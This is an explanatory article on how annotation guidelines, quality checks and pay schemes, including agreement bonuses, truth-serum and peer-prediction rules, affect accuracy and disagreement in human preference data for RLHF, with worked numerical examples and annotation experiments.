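# How annotation guidelines and worker incentives shape disagreement and judgment in human feedback data

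## How human judgments become training data for AI models

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called annotators, to judge the chatbots' responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two or more candidate responses, then marks which response is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments, known as preference data, and train their models on them. Annotators follow written guidelines on how to judge, and a developer or an intermediary company sets the rules for checking and paying for their work. The guidelines, checks and pay can each change which response an annotator marks. For example, an annotator who prefers the shorter of two responses may still mark the longer one because the guidelines reward detail, or because a reviewer rejected the last short response she picked. This affects both the accuracy of the data and their pluralism, meaning how well they preserve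 the range of reasonable views that people hold.

The training method that made this work a large business is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model of this kind, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Developers add this further training in three steps. They train the model on example answers, collect human comparisons of responses and train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the first model until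 its responses earn higher scores from the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained using the recipe that others copied. Annotators preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with automatically checkable answers, and they get many of their comparisons from other AI models, mostly because these are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He doubts that AI feedback will ever fully replace human feedback, and his rule of thumb is that human data are noisier but less biased than AI data. Whether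 human data are in fact less biased depends a good deal on the instructions and pay that annotators receive.

### One comparison from start to finish

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate how annotators disagree over length.

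Before anyone reads such a pair, the developer chooses the prompts and generates the responses, preferably with a recent version of the model in training, because comparisons of another model's writing are less useful for training it. The developer usually also hires a vendor to supply the labels. According to *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the same textbook, the two sides agree on detailed instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. The first batches serve partly to calibrate the annotators, and the developer expects to discard more data from them than from later ones. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

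An annotator can't tell from the necklace question whether the asker wants a checklist or a sentence. A guideline to prefer the shortest complete answer would favour the 53-word answer, while one that rewards thoroughness would favour the 356-word one. Without either guideline, the annotator has to rely on taste or guess what the asker wants. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to infer what the prompt's writer intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

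The annotator then compares the two responses on a scale. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point version, which Anthropic used in early work, has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better". Some projects instead use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria, often weighted. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the first criterion, marked as a hard rule, is that the response contain exactly five. An AI judge can apply a rubric to thousands of responses, so people may exercise judgment only when writing or checking the criteria.

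The label then goes to review, where a second person may accept it, change it, or score the annotator's work. That score can later determine who stays on the project, and the outcome of the review may also determine whether the annotator is paid for the task. The data vendor micro1 treats review as a separate stage with its own record, and requires annotators to pass a project's benchmark tasks before they start production work.

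When several people judge the same pair of responses, the standard way to combine their answers is a majority vote. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, has three to five. The first public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement. The training data usually contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, without the dissenting votes or the wording of the guidelines.

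### From a stored label to a trained chatbot

The reward model gives each response a single number, r. To connect those numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula comes from assuming that every response has a positive strength p, and that people choose A over B with probability pA / (pA + pB). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the expression above. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both does not change the probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

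Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. The penalty, or loss, for each stored comparison is −log P(chosen response preferred). When the model scores the long necklace answer one point higher than the short one, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the long answer and about 1.31 if they chose the short one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 prompts for this stage and saved labour by having annotators rank four to nine responses at once, because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

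Bradley-Terry treats each choice as a noisy measurement of one underlying quality. Suppose three of four annotators pick the long necklace answer. If the developer keeps all four labels, the best fit for that pair alone gives the long answer a lead of log 3, about 1.1 points, which reproduces the 75% split. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and the data for that pair sets no limit on it. Neither method distinguishes between a fourth annotator who misread the page and one who consistently prefers short answers.

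In the last step, the chatbot writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This optimisation can magnify a majority's taste well beyond its share of the votes. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same labelled pairs, with methods such as direct preference optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

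### Checks, pay and penalties

A gold question is a task with an answer fixed in advance, mixed in with ordinary tasks to check the annotator. A question such as whether a response is in French catches people who are not reading. On the necklace question, the fixed answer would be somebody's opinion, and an annotator could fail by disagreeing with it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) takes tests against the designers' own labels as a clear sign that the designers want annotators to reproduce their judgment. That can be sensible, but a project that claims to collect annotators' own views defeats its stated purpose if it removes people for missing gold answers.

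How well gold questions work also depends on who picked them. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had done or managed annotation. Two of the ten warned that gold labels that do not represent the concept being annotated will systematically miss the problems they are meant to catch. Gold questions can also help detect drift, the tendency of a person's labels to change over weeks of work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this purpose.

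Time limits cap how long an annotator may spend on a task, or how much of that time is paid. Reading 356 words takes a minute or two, and checking a factual claim in them takes longer. A tight limit therefore gives annotators a reason to judge by what they can see at a glance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two such errors as common in preference data: annotators see longer answers as more helpful, and they prefer fluent wrong answers to hesitant correct ones.

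Pay takes two basic forms, hourly and per-task. When an annotator is paid by the hour, neither care nor dawdling reduces her pay. When she is paid a fixed sum per item, every extra minute of thought lowers her hourly earnings. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* makes a similar criticism of contracts between AI developers and vendors, arguing that a fixed price per task pushes the vendor to use the cheapest labour and do as little review as it can get away with. Mercor is a vendor promoting its own pricing model, but the mechanism is plausible. A project may add a bonus to either form of pay, for example for accuracy on gold questions. Agreement pay is a bonus for matching other annotators' answers or a penalty for differing from them.

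Pay rates vary widely. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes a researcher who signed up to write hard reasoning questions for OpenAI and earned $100 an hour. At the low end, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a worker's actual hourly earnings are about a third below the advertised rate.

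Penalties link pay to judgment most directly. A project can reject work without paying for it, or remove the annotator, which ends her income from that source. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research on managers who treated every low-agreement answer as an error and refused to pay large numbers of people, even though so much disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear. An annotator who can lose pay for an unexpected answer has an incentive to predict what the checker expects.

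### Whose view the instructions ask for

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation, and most later discussion builds on that distinction. In descriptive annotation, people report their own views, and the resulting dataset resembles a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, people apply the single standard set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. A sociologist studying attitudes to offensive speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues also showed, using hate speech labels, that detailed prescriptive guidelines can raise agreement a great deal.

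Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Under a descriptive scheme, it may be what the researcher hoped to record, but it may also be a mistake, and it is hard to tell which without a correct answer to check against. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of projects that never choose between the two schemes, because the resulting datasets are neither a survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent application of any one belief.

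Preference data for chatbots often reflect a mix of written rules and annotators' own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues gave annotators written rules, but also asked them to infer the user's intention and use their best judgment. They told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same careful person could reach opposite verdicts on a harmful request at the two stages. Small differences in wording can also change what annotators judge. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Annotators answer the first by applying the developer's judgment and the second by predicting other people's reactions, so neither question collects their own opinion.

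### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. Expressed as a percentage it flatters any task in which one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two annotators label 200 responses as harmless or harmful, each calls 80% of them harmless, and they agree on 150, or 75%. If each had scattered labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "harmless" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both "harmful" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance alone gives 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

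kappa = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.07 / 0.32 ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa here reflects real disagreement about which responses were harmful. The annotators must have agreed that 135 responses were harmless and 15 were harmful, and disagreed on the other 50. At least one of them flagged 65 responses as harmful, and they agreed on fewer than a quarter of those. If each had used the two labels equally often, the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

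Annotator agreement on preference data is modest. Ouyang and colleagues reported that annotators they had picked with a screening test agreed 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high. A second group, from the same vendors but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, which is a slight reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a weighted version that penalises large differences on the scale more than small ones. Researchers have not settled what counts as good agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures, all of which have critics. Most of the managers they interviewed pursued high agreement while conceding that it does not imply correct labels. The managers felt they needed the number for outsiders to take the data seriously.

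Kappa corrects only for agreement that occurs by chance, so two annotators who always choose the longer response without reading either one will have a kappa of 1.

A much rarer check is self-consistency, or how often an annotator gives the same answer when they see the same item again. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive that found 56 reporting it. One of their interviewees was not sure that anyone had ever measured it.

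### Four sources of disagreement

Annotators can disagree because one of them was careless, whether from fatigue, judging by keywords, or clicking through tasks for the money. They can also disagree because one lacks knowledge. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks about finding a generator of a multiplicative group of integers, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A diligent annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss the error. Ambiguous items or instructions can also cause disagreement. Another HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model describes itself as a server, and in the other it displays a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations of the prompt. Finally, annotators may hold different values. A MultiPref prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a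 pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some ways. Some annotators would disagree about these responses however attentive or expert they were.

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Retraining or removing annotators can help with carelessness, which is the only cause for which penalties might make sense. If annotators lack knowledge, the developer needs to recruit different people or allow more time for research. Ambiguity needs better guidelines or better prompts. When annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer must either keep both answers or decide whose answer counts, and writing a clearer rule is a way of deciding whose answer counts.

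Published taxonomies divide the causes of disagreement differently. Harvey and colleagues separate unclear instructions from items that lack the information needed for an answer, and they add a category for labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adapts an older scheme that has three categories, the content, the guidelines and the annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses only two, noise to remove and signal to keep. The causes also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people may read an ambiguous sentence differently depending on their background, so a vague item brings out a difference between groups.

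Self-consistency only partly helps to sort the cases. A careless annotator will often change her answer the second time, but someone with a firm conviction and someone with a firm false belief will both repeat theirs. The four headings also omit annotators who may be attentive and well informed but still have no view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question.

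Agreement is at least as hard to interpret as disagreement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had annotated trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Her team could not agree on whether an exchange with interruptions contained one instance or three, so they applied each label to a longer stretch of text, expecting agreement to improve. As a result, three references to a woman's sexual behaviour now counted as one, although the researcher noted that repetition adds to the effect on a listener.

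Suppose all four annotators mark the 356-word necklace answer as better. They may each have found it more useful. They may have followed a guideline that rewards thoroughness, while privately thinking the answer was long-winded for a simple question. Or they may have learned from past rejections that reviewers favor longer responses, and chosen it so they would be paid. The stored label and the kappa are the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to change the guidelines or the pay while keeping the items fixed, and see whether the labels change.

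## What economic theory predicts when pay depends on agreement

Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair of responses, and 70 prefer response A while 30 prefer response B. None of them knows the totals, but each reasonably treats her own preference as evidence about the others'. Suppose also that each starts with the belief she would have if she had seen four colleagues judge the pair and one had chosen B. Counting herself as a fifth case, an annotator who prefers A expects one in five of the others (20%) to choose B, while an annotator who prefers B expects two in five (40%).

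The developer now pays a one-dollar bonus to anyone whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. An annotator who prefers B thinks a colleague will report A with probability 0.6, so she expects to earn 60 cents for reporting A and 40 for reporting B. Honesty therefore costs her 20 cents an item. An annotator who prefers A expects 80 cents for honestly reporting A and 20 for reporting B. If everyone who prefers B reports A instead, the developer receives 100 votes for A and a perfect agreement score. The incentive to switch also grows as more people switch, because an annotator who expects everyone else to report A expects to earn nothing for reporting B.

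Paying for agreement doesn't tempt every annotator to misreport. Kamble, Shah and colleagues (2015) point out in *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* that an annotator with no particular reason to think her view unusual will often do best by reporting it, since the next person probably shares it. The temptation starts when she believes that most people disagree with her. Theory therefore predicts that the data will mainly lose answers that annotators think are unpopular, and they may be wrong about which those are. If most annotators preferred A but each of them thought that most colleagues preferred B, they would report B, and the developer would record the opposite of what the majority thought.

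### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a payment rule meant to remove this bias towards consensus. Each annotator gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out "more common than collectively predicted". For an answer k, the score is

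score(k) = log(share who gave k / geometric mean of the predictions for k)

The geometric mean of 100 predictions is the hundredth root of their product. In the example, 70 people predict 20% for B and 30 people predict 40%, so the geometric mean is 0.2^0.7 × 0.4^0.3, or about 24.6%. B's actual share is 30%, so its score is log(0.30/0.246), about +0.20. For A, the same two groups predict 80% and 60%, so the geometric mean is about 73.4%. A's actual share is 70%, so its score is log(0.70/0.734), about −0.05. The minority answer, B, scores higher because people underestimated its share.

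A second component rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and here it is about -0.03 for the A-holders and -0.02 for the B-holders. The two components sum to exactly zero across all 100 annotators, so a developer using the rule would also have to pay a flat wage. Otherwise, the 70 A-holders would owe money to the 30 B-holders.

The A-holders had to choose before seeing the totals, so they could only go by the scores they expected. An A-holder expects 20% of people to choose B and the group's geometric-mean prediction for B to be about 23%, so she expects B to score −0.14 and A +0.06. A B-holder expects 40% to choose B and the group's prediction to be about 26%, so she expects B to score +0.42 and A −0.17. These figures treat each annotator's expected share as certain, a shortcut that Witkowski and Parkes (2014) also use in *A Robust Bayesian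 Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Averaging over all the shares she thinks possible changes the numbers, but the honest answer still has the higher expected score. Each annotator believes that the group underestimates how common her own answer is, so she expects to gain by telling the truth. Prelec's own illustration, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), is a man who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners and lies about it. He would still probably guess that such behaviour is more common than other people think.

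The proof assumes that all annotators start from the same beliefs (a common prior) and revise them correctly, so that their predictions differ only because their own answers differ. The developer doesn't have to know what those beliefs are. The proof also assumes a large number of respondents. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three respondents in which an honest one expects a score of −0.45 and a liar +0.30. How many respondents the rule needs depends on the common prior, which the developer doesn't know. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have at most five annotators per pair, which is too few to rely on Prelec's original formula.

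Witkowski and Parkes fixed this for questions with two possible answers. Their version takes a second annotator's prediction for B, raises it if the first annotator reports B, lowers it if she reports A, and scores the adjusted figure against a third annotator's answer. It uses the quadratic rule, which pays 2y − y² if an event with stated probability y happens and 1 − y² if it doesn't. Under this rule, a person earns the most on average by stating her true probability. In the running example, with only three annotators, someone whose true answer is B expects 0.73 for reporting B and 0.60 for reporting A, and someone whose true answer is A expects 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B.

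Kamble and colleagues object that predicting other people's answers is extra work, which the developer has to pay for, and that correct Bayesian updating is too much to expect from casual online workers. They also object to the assumption that annotators are statistically alike. That assumption suits a survey about waiting times at a government office, where each visitor is in effect a random draw, but not judgments in which some people are consistently stricter or better informed than others.

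The rule works only while annotators are unsure how opinion divides, which is a further problem for long-running projects. Once annotators have learned that about 30% of people prefer the shorter response on questions of a certain kind, everyone predicts 30%, the ratio for both answers is close to one, and both score close to zero. The rule also doesn't check whether a sincere judgment is correct. If the 30 annotators who preferred B had all missed a factual error in it, they would earn the same +0.20. A field test of a truth-serum prompt, covered later with the other pay experiments, gives some evidence on whether workers respond to such a rule as the theory supposes.

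### Peer prediction and lazy consensus

Under the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), annotators report only their answers, and the developer works out their predictions for them. In the example, the developer knows that a B-holder expects 40% of colleagues to choose B and an A-holder expects 20%. When an annotator reports B, the developer enters a prediction of 40% for her and scores it against a colleague's answer with the quadratic rule. A B-holder then expects 0.76 for reporting B and 0.72 for reporting A, while an A-holder expects 0.84 for A and 0.80 for B. Honest reporting has the higher expected score in both cases, but only by 0.04. The method also requires the developer to know the common prior, which means knowing a good deal about opinion on a pair of responses that nobody has judged yet.

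Honesty is also only one possible outcome. Economists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing hers alone. Suppose every annotator reports A without reading anything. Each earns 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, while an annotator who reports B instead gets 0.84. Always reporting A is therefore an equilibrium too, and it saves annotators the reading while paying more than the average of about 0.82 that honest annotators earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, observe the same defect in the repaired truth serum, where constant reports earn the highest possible reward. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that under very weak conditions, uninformative equilibria are unavoidable in any scheme that pays for answers nobody can verify.

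Dasgupta and Ghosh can't remove lazy consensus either, but they can make it unprofitable. Their rule uses the fact that each annotator does many tasks:

reward = agreement on this item − agreement expected from the two annotators' answers on other items

Suppose two annotators check responses for factual errors, and half the responses contain one. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Each reports an error half the time, so they would agree on 50% of items by chance, and each earns the difference, an average of 0.18 per item. If both always report "no error", they agree every time, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Under this payment rule, careful, honest work becomes the best-paid equilibrium.

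The rule is less suited to preference data, though, because Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true answer and that an attentive worker will find it at least half the time. An annotator might always prefer the shorter response while 70% of her colleagues always prefer the longer one. The responses appear in random order, so chance agreement on "first" or "second" is 50%. If she answers honestly, she matches 30% of her colleagues and earns −0.20 per item, so the rule penalizes her taste as if it were incompetence. She would earn +0.20 per item by pretending to prefer longer responses.

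The other weakness is that annotators can earn more by following a superficial cue than by reading honestly. The lazy worker in their model gives answers unrelated to the item, but the answers of an annotator who always picks the longer response vary with the item. If everyone does this, they agree 100% of the time against an expected 50% and earn 0.50 each. If they read honestly, and 70% prefer the longer response while 30% prefer the shorter, they match on 58% of items and earn 0.08.

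Kamble and colleagues keep the simplicity of matching, without asking annotators to predict anything, but pay more for matches on rarer answers. Suppose that a quarter of all answers over a large batch of similar items are B. A developer could then pay, for example, $4.00 for a match on B and $1.33 for a match on A, so that before reading an item an annotator expects a dollar either way. After reading it, an annotator whose own answer is B expects $1.60 for reporting B and $0.80 for reporting A, while one whose answer is A expects $1.07 for reporting A and $0.80 for reporting B.

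The scheme requires answers to mean the same thing from one item to the next. "Response A" on one screen is unrelated to "response A" on another. If the order is random, each label comes up half the time, so agreeing on A pays the same as agreeing on B, and the scheme becomes ordinary agreement pay. To avoid this, the developer would have to recode the answers, for example as "longer" and "shorter" or "refused" and "complied", which means deciding beforehand which difference matters. Kamble and colleagues also show that when annotators differ systematically, no scheme of this kind can guarantee truthful answers without further assumptions about how they differ.

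### What matching pay collects

A developer can pay annotators simply for agreeing without assuming anything about what they believe. Waggoner and Chen study this kind of payment, starting from an online game in which two players see the same picture and score points if they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because her partner may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that paying for closeness between two answers creates an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, meaning what both of them know, both know that the other knows, and so on. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more unless the designer makes assumptions about who knows what. The truth serum and peer prediction can guarantee more only because they rely on such assumptions.

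The guidelines are close to common knowledge among annotators, since everyone has read them and knows that the others have too. Annotators can also all see a response's length and layout, but one annotator's suspicion that a citation is invented is private. Paying for agreement should therefore lead annotators to follow the guidelines where these are clear, and to rely on surface features where the guidelines don't cover the case. That may suit a prescriptive project, but it works against a descriptive one, which aims to collect annotators' own judgments.

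Annotators' answers can also be worse than those based on common knowledge alone. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example that translates easily to fact-checking. Suppose 40% of responses contain no error, 35% contain a subtle error and 25% a blatant one. An expert notices every error but can't tell which ones a layperson would spot. A layperson notices only the blatant ones. Each earns a bonus if they agree on whether the response is correct.

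When the expert finds an error, the chance that it is subtle is 35/60, or 58%, in which case the layperson will call the response correct. To match him, she calls it correct too. The layperson reasons that the expert will now always report "correct", so he does the same even when he sees a blatant error. They agree on every item, although 60% of the responses contain errors and both of them are certain of the error in a quarter of all cases. They would be right more often if they always reported an error. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be made arbitrarily bad, with both players always giving an answer that is almost always false.

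### Annotators who flip coins

An annotator may also have no judgment to report because she didn't read the item. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model her as someone who attends to a fraction η of items and flips a coin on the rest. If a share p of the population prefers A, then

P(she reports A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 90% of people prefer A, and annotators attend to 60% of items and guess at random on the rest. A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74% of the labels. A fully attentive population in which 74% prefer A would produce the same split, so collecting more labels from new annotators won't distinguish the two cases. A reward model fitted to these labels gives A a lead of about 1.05 points, whereas the 90% preference would justify about 2.2. But if the annotators were attentive, a developer who corrects for carelessness will understate a real minority's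 views. The 70 to 30 split in the earlier example could likewise come from 100 people who all prefer A but read only two items in five and guess on the rest.

Liu and colleagues propose to separate the cases by showing some items to the same annotator twice. In their model

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ stands for the wavering of an annotator who is paying attention. If δ is zero, the annotators who attend to 60% of items repeat their answers 80% of the time, and the fully attentive ones always do.

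This works only if attentive people have stable preferences. If everyone reads carefully but is undecided, choosing A 74% of the time, two answers from the same person match 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62% of the time, and careful annotators look worse than the coin-flippers. The formula also assumes that an annotator either reads an item on both viewings or skips it on both. If she instead decides afresh each time, and reads on 60% of viewings, she gives the same answer twice on only 68% of items even if her preferences are perfectly stable, and the formula would estimate her attention at 36%. An annotator who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score, because her answers always match.

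### Expert checks and repeated items

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly when reasonable people disagree. They put the chance that annotator and expert agree at (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the two lean the same way and η is the annotator's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin-flipper to 1 for someone perfectly attentive. On an item that divides opinion 70 to 30, with an expert drawn from the same population, c is 0.16, so a perfectly attentive annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. When items are repeated instead, a perfectly attentive annotator gives the same answer twice 99% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, assuming the 2% wavering that Liu and colleagues use in their simulations.

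One repeated item therefore carries much more information than one expert check. By their formula, if an annotator attends to 60% of items, a repeated item carries about 57 times as much information on 70–30 questions and about three times as much on 90–10 questions. This advantage depends heavily on the 2%. A later section covers the inconsistency that researchers have measured in real datasets.

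Liu and colleagues also used the preference probabilities in four datasets to estimate how many expert checks a company would need. For three of them, it took 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce the risk of misjudging an annotator to a reasonable level, even with an ideal expert who knew the true probabilities. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, and a company that can afford to have experts check several hundred of them might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. The fourth dataset, Skywork, contains mostly clear-cut pairs and needs far fewer checks.

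Tying pay to agreement with an expert can also reward annotators for not reading. Suppose only 30% of a group prefers A, but the expert chooses A 90% of the time. An annotator from that group who reads carefully would agree with the expert on 34% of items, but would agree on 50%, and so earn more, by flipping a coin.

### Bonuses, sliding scales and gold questions

Once the company can check annotators' work, it has to tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. A binary contract pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the annotator passes a test, such as repeating her answer on 18 of 20 duplicated items. A linear contract pays in proportion to the number of items that pass. They measure each contract by how much worse the company does than it could if it observed the annotator's attention directly.

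In the 18-of-20 test, ignoring wavering, an annotator who attends to 90% of items wins the bonus 92% of the time, and one who attends to 60% wins it about 21% of the time, so the result depends partly on luck. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators are risk-averse, meaning they would take a certain $10 over an even chance of $20 or nothing, so the company has to pay extra to compensate them for this risk. A threshold also gives annotators near the pass mark a strong incentive to take extra care, but gives those well above or below it very little.

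With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract and to 1/√(n log n) under the binary one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it to a quarter in the first case and to about 44% in the second. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract improves on the 1/n rate, although another contract could be better by a constant factor. Earlier work found binary contracts optimal, with a shortfall that shrinks exponentially, but it assumed that workers choose from a short list of effort levels. But an annotator can be slightly more or less careful, and small differences are hard to detect.

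The result is about paying for attention in a model where inattentive workers answer by coin flip. It doesn't show that paying workers in proportion to their agreement with colleagues is safe. The worker holding B at the start of this section had that kind of linear contract, earning a dollar per match.

Gold questions fit the same framework. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be highly certain, so that a wrong response is strong evidence of inattention, and the question should look like an ordinary task, so that annotators can't save their effort for the gold questions. They used a reward model to help pick such questions and tested them on the crowdwork platform Prolific. They report that the questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than standard attention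 checks did.

The certainty criterion partly protects people with minority views because it keeps contested questions, such as the gold or silver necklace, out of the test, but the test therefore measures care only on easy items. In the same paper's second model of carelessness, inattention makes the difference between responses harder to see instead of replacing judgment with a coin flip. When one response is better by five points on the Bradley-Terry scale, a fully committed annotator picks it 99% of the time, and one whose commitment is half as strong picks it 92% of the time. When the difference is one point, the figures are 73% and 62%. Under this model, an annotator can look nearly perfect on obvious gold questions while adding considerable noise to close comparisons.

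### Effort moves to what is measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general argument about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. In a simple version, a worker divides her time between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. She earns a bonus b for each unit of t₁, and her time costs her C(t₁ + t₂), whichever task she spends it on. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

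b·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If there is any bonus for the measured task, however small, the worker does best to spend no time on the unmeasured one (t₂ = 0), because it takes as much effort per minute and earns nothing. On a flat wage, she has no reason to favour either task. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people don't mind a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. They conclude that when an important part of the job can't be measured, it can be best to pay no bonus even for the part that can.

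For an annotator, the measured task might be matching her colleagues and the unmeasured one checking whether a response is true. Suppose a fluent response contains a false claim, and 70% of annotators prefer it at a glance. An annotator who spends five minutes finding the error will match 30% of her colleagues if she marks the response down and 70% if she prefers it anyway, so she earns no more than if she hadn't checked. Paying annotators for self-consistency has a similar effect, since the easiest way to give the same answer twice is to follow a simple rule such as choosing the longer response.

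The argument for flat pay depends on annotators doing some careful work without a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume instead that unmonitored annotators will drift into answering at random to save effort. If they are right, a developer that pays a flat wage and checks nothing will get random answers.

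## Experiments that vary the instructions

Röttger and colleagues tested whether guidelines can replace annotators' own opinions. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the second group but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

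Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78), compared with 73.9% (0.20) for those who reported their personal feelings and 72.5% (0.15) for the control group. The control group was also asked about criteria instead of feelings, but was given only a short definition. It agreed no more than the group reporting personal feelings, so the question alone can't explain the higher agreement under detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the posts that divided the control group and those that divided the personal-feelings group. Annotators given a short definition apparently interpret it according to their own views.

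Annotators with guidelines do not appear to have reached higher agreement by calling almost every post harmless. The published percentages and kappas imply that the rarer label made up roughly 17% of all labels in the guidelines group and 20% in the other two, so annotators were still using both labels.

The experiment shows that 20 people can apply one standard fairly uniformly, but not that the standard is good. A guideline to mark a post as hateful if and only if it contains a swear word would probably produce even higher agreement, but it would mislabel politely worded racism and friendly banter that includes swearing.

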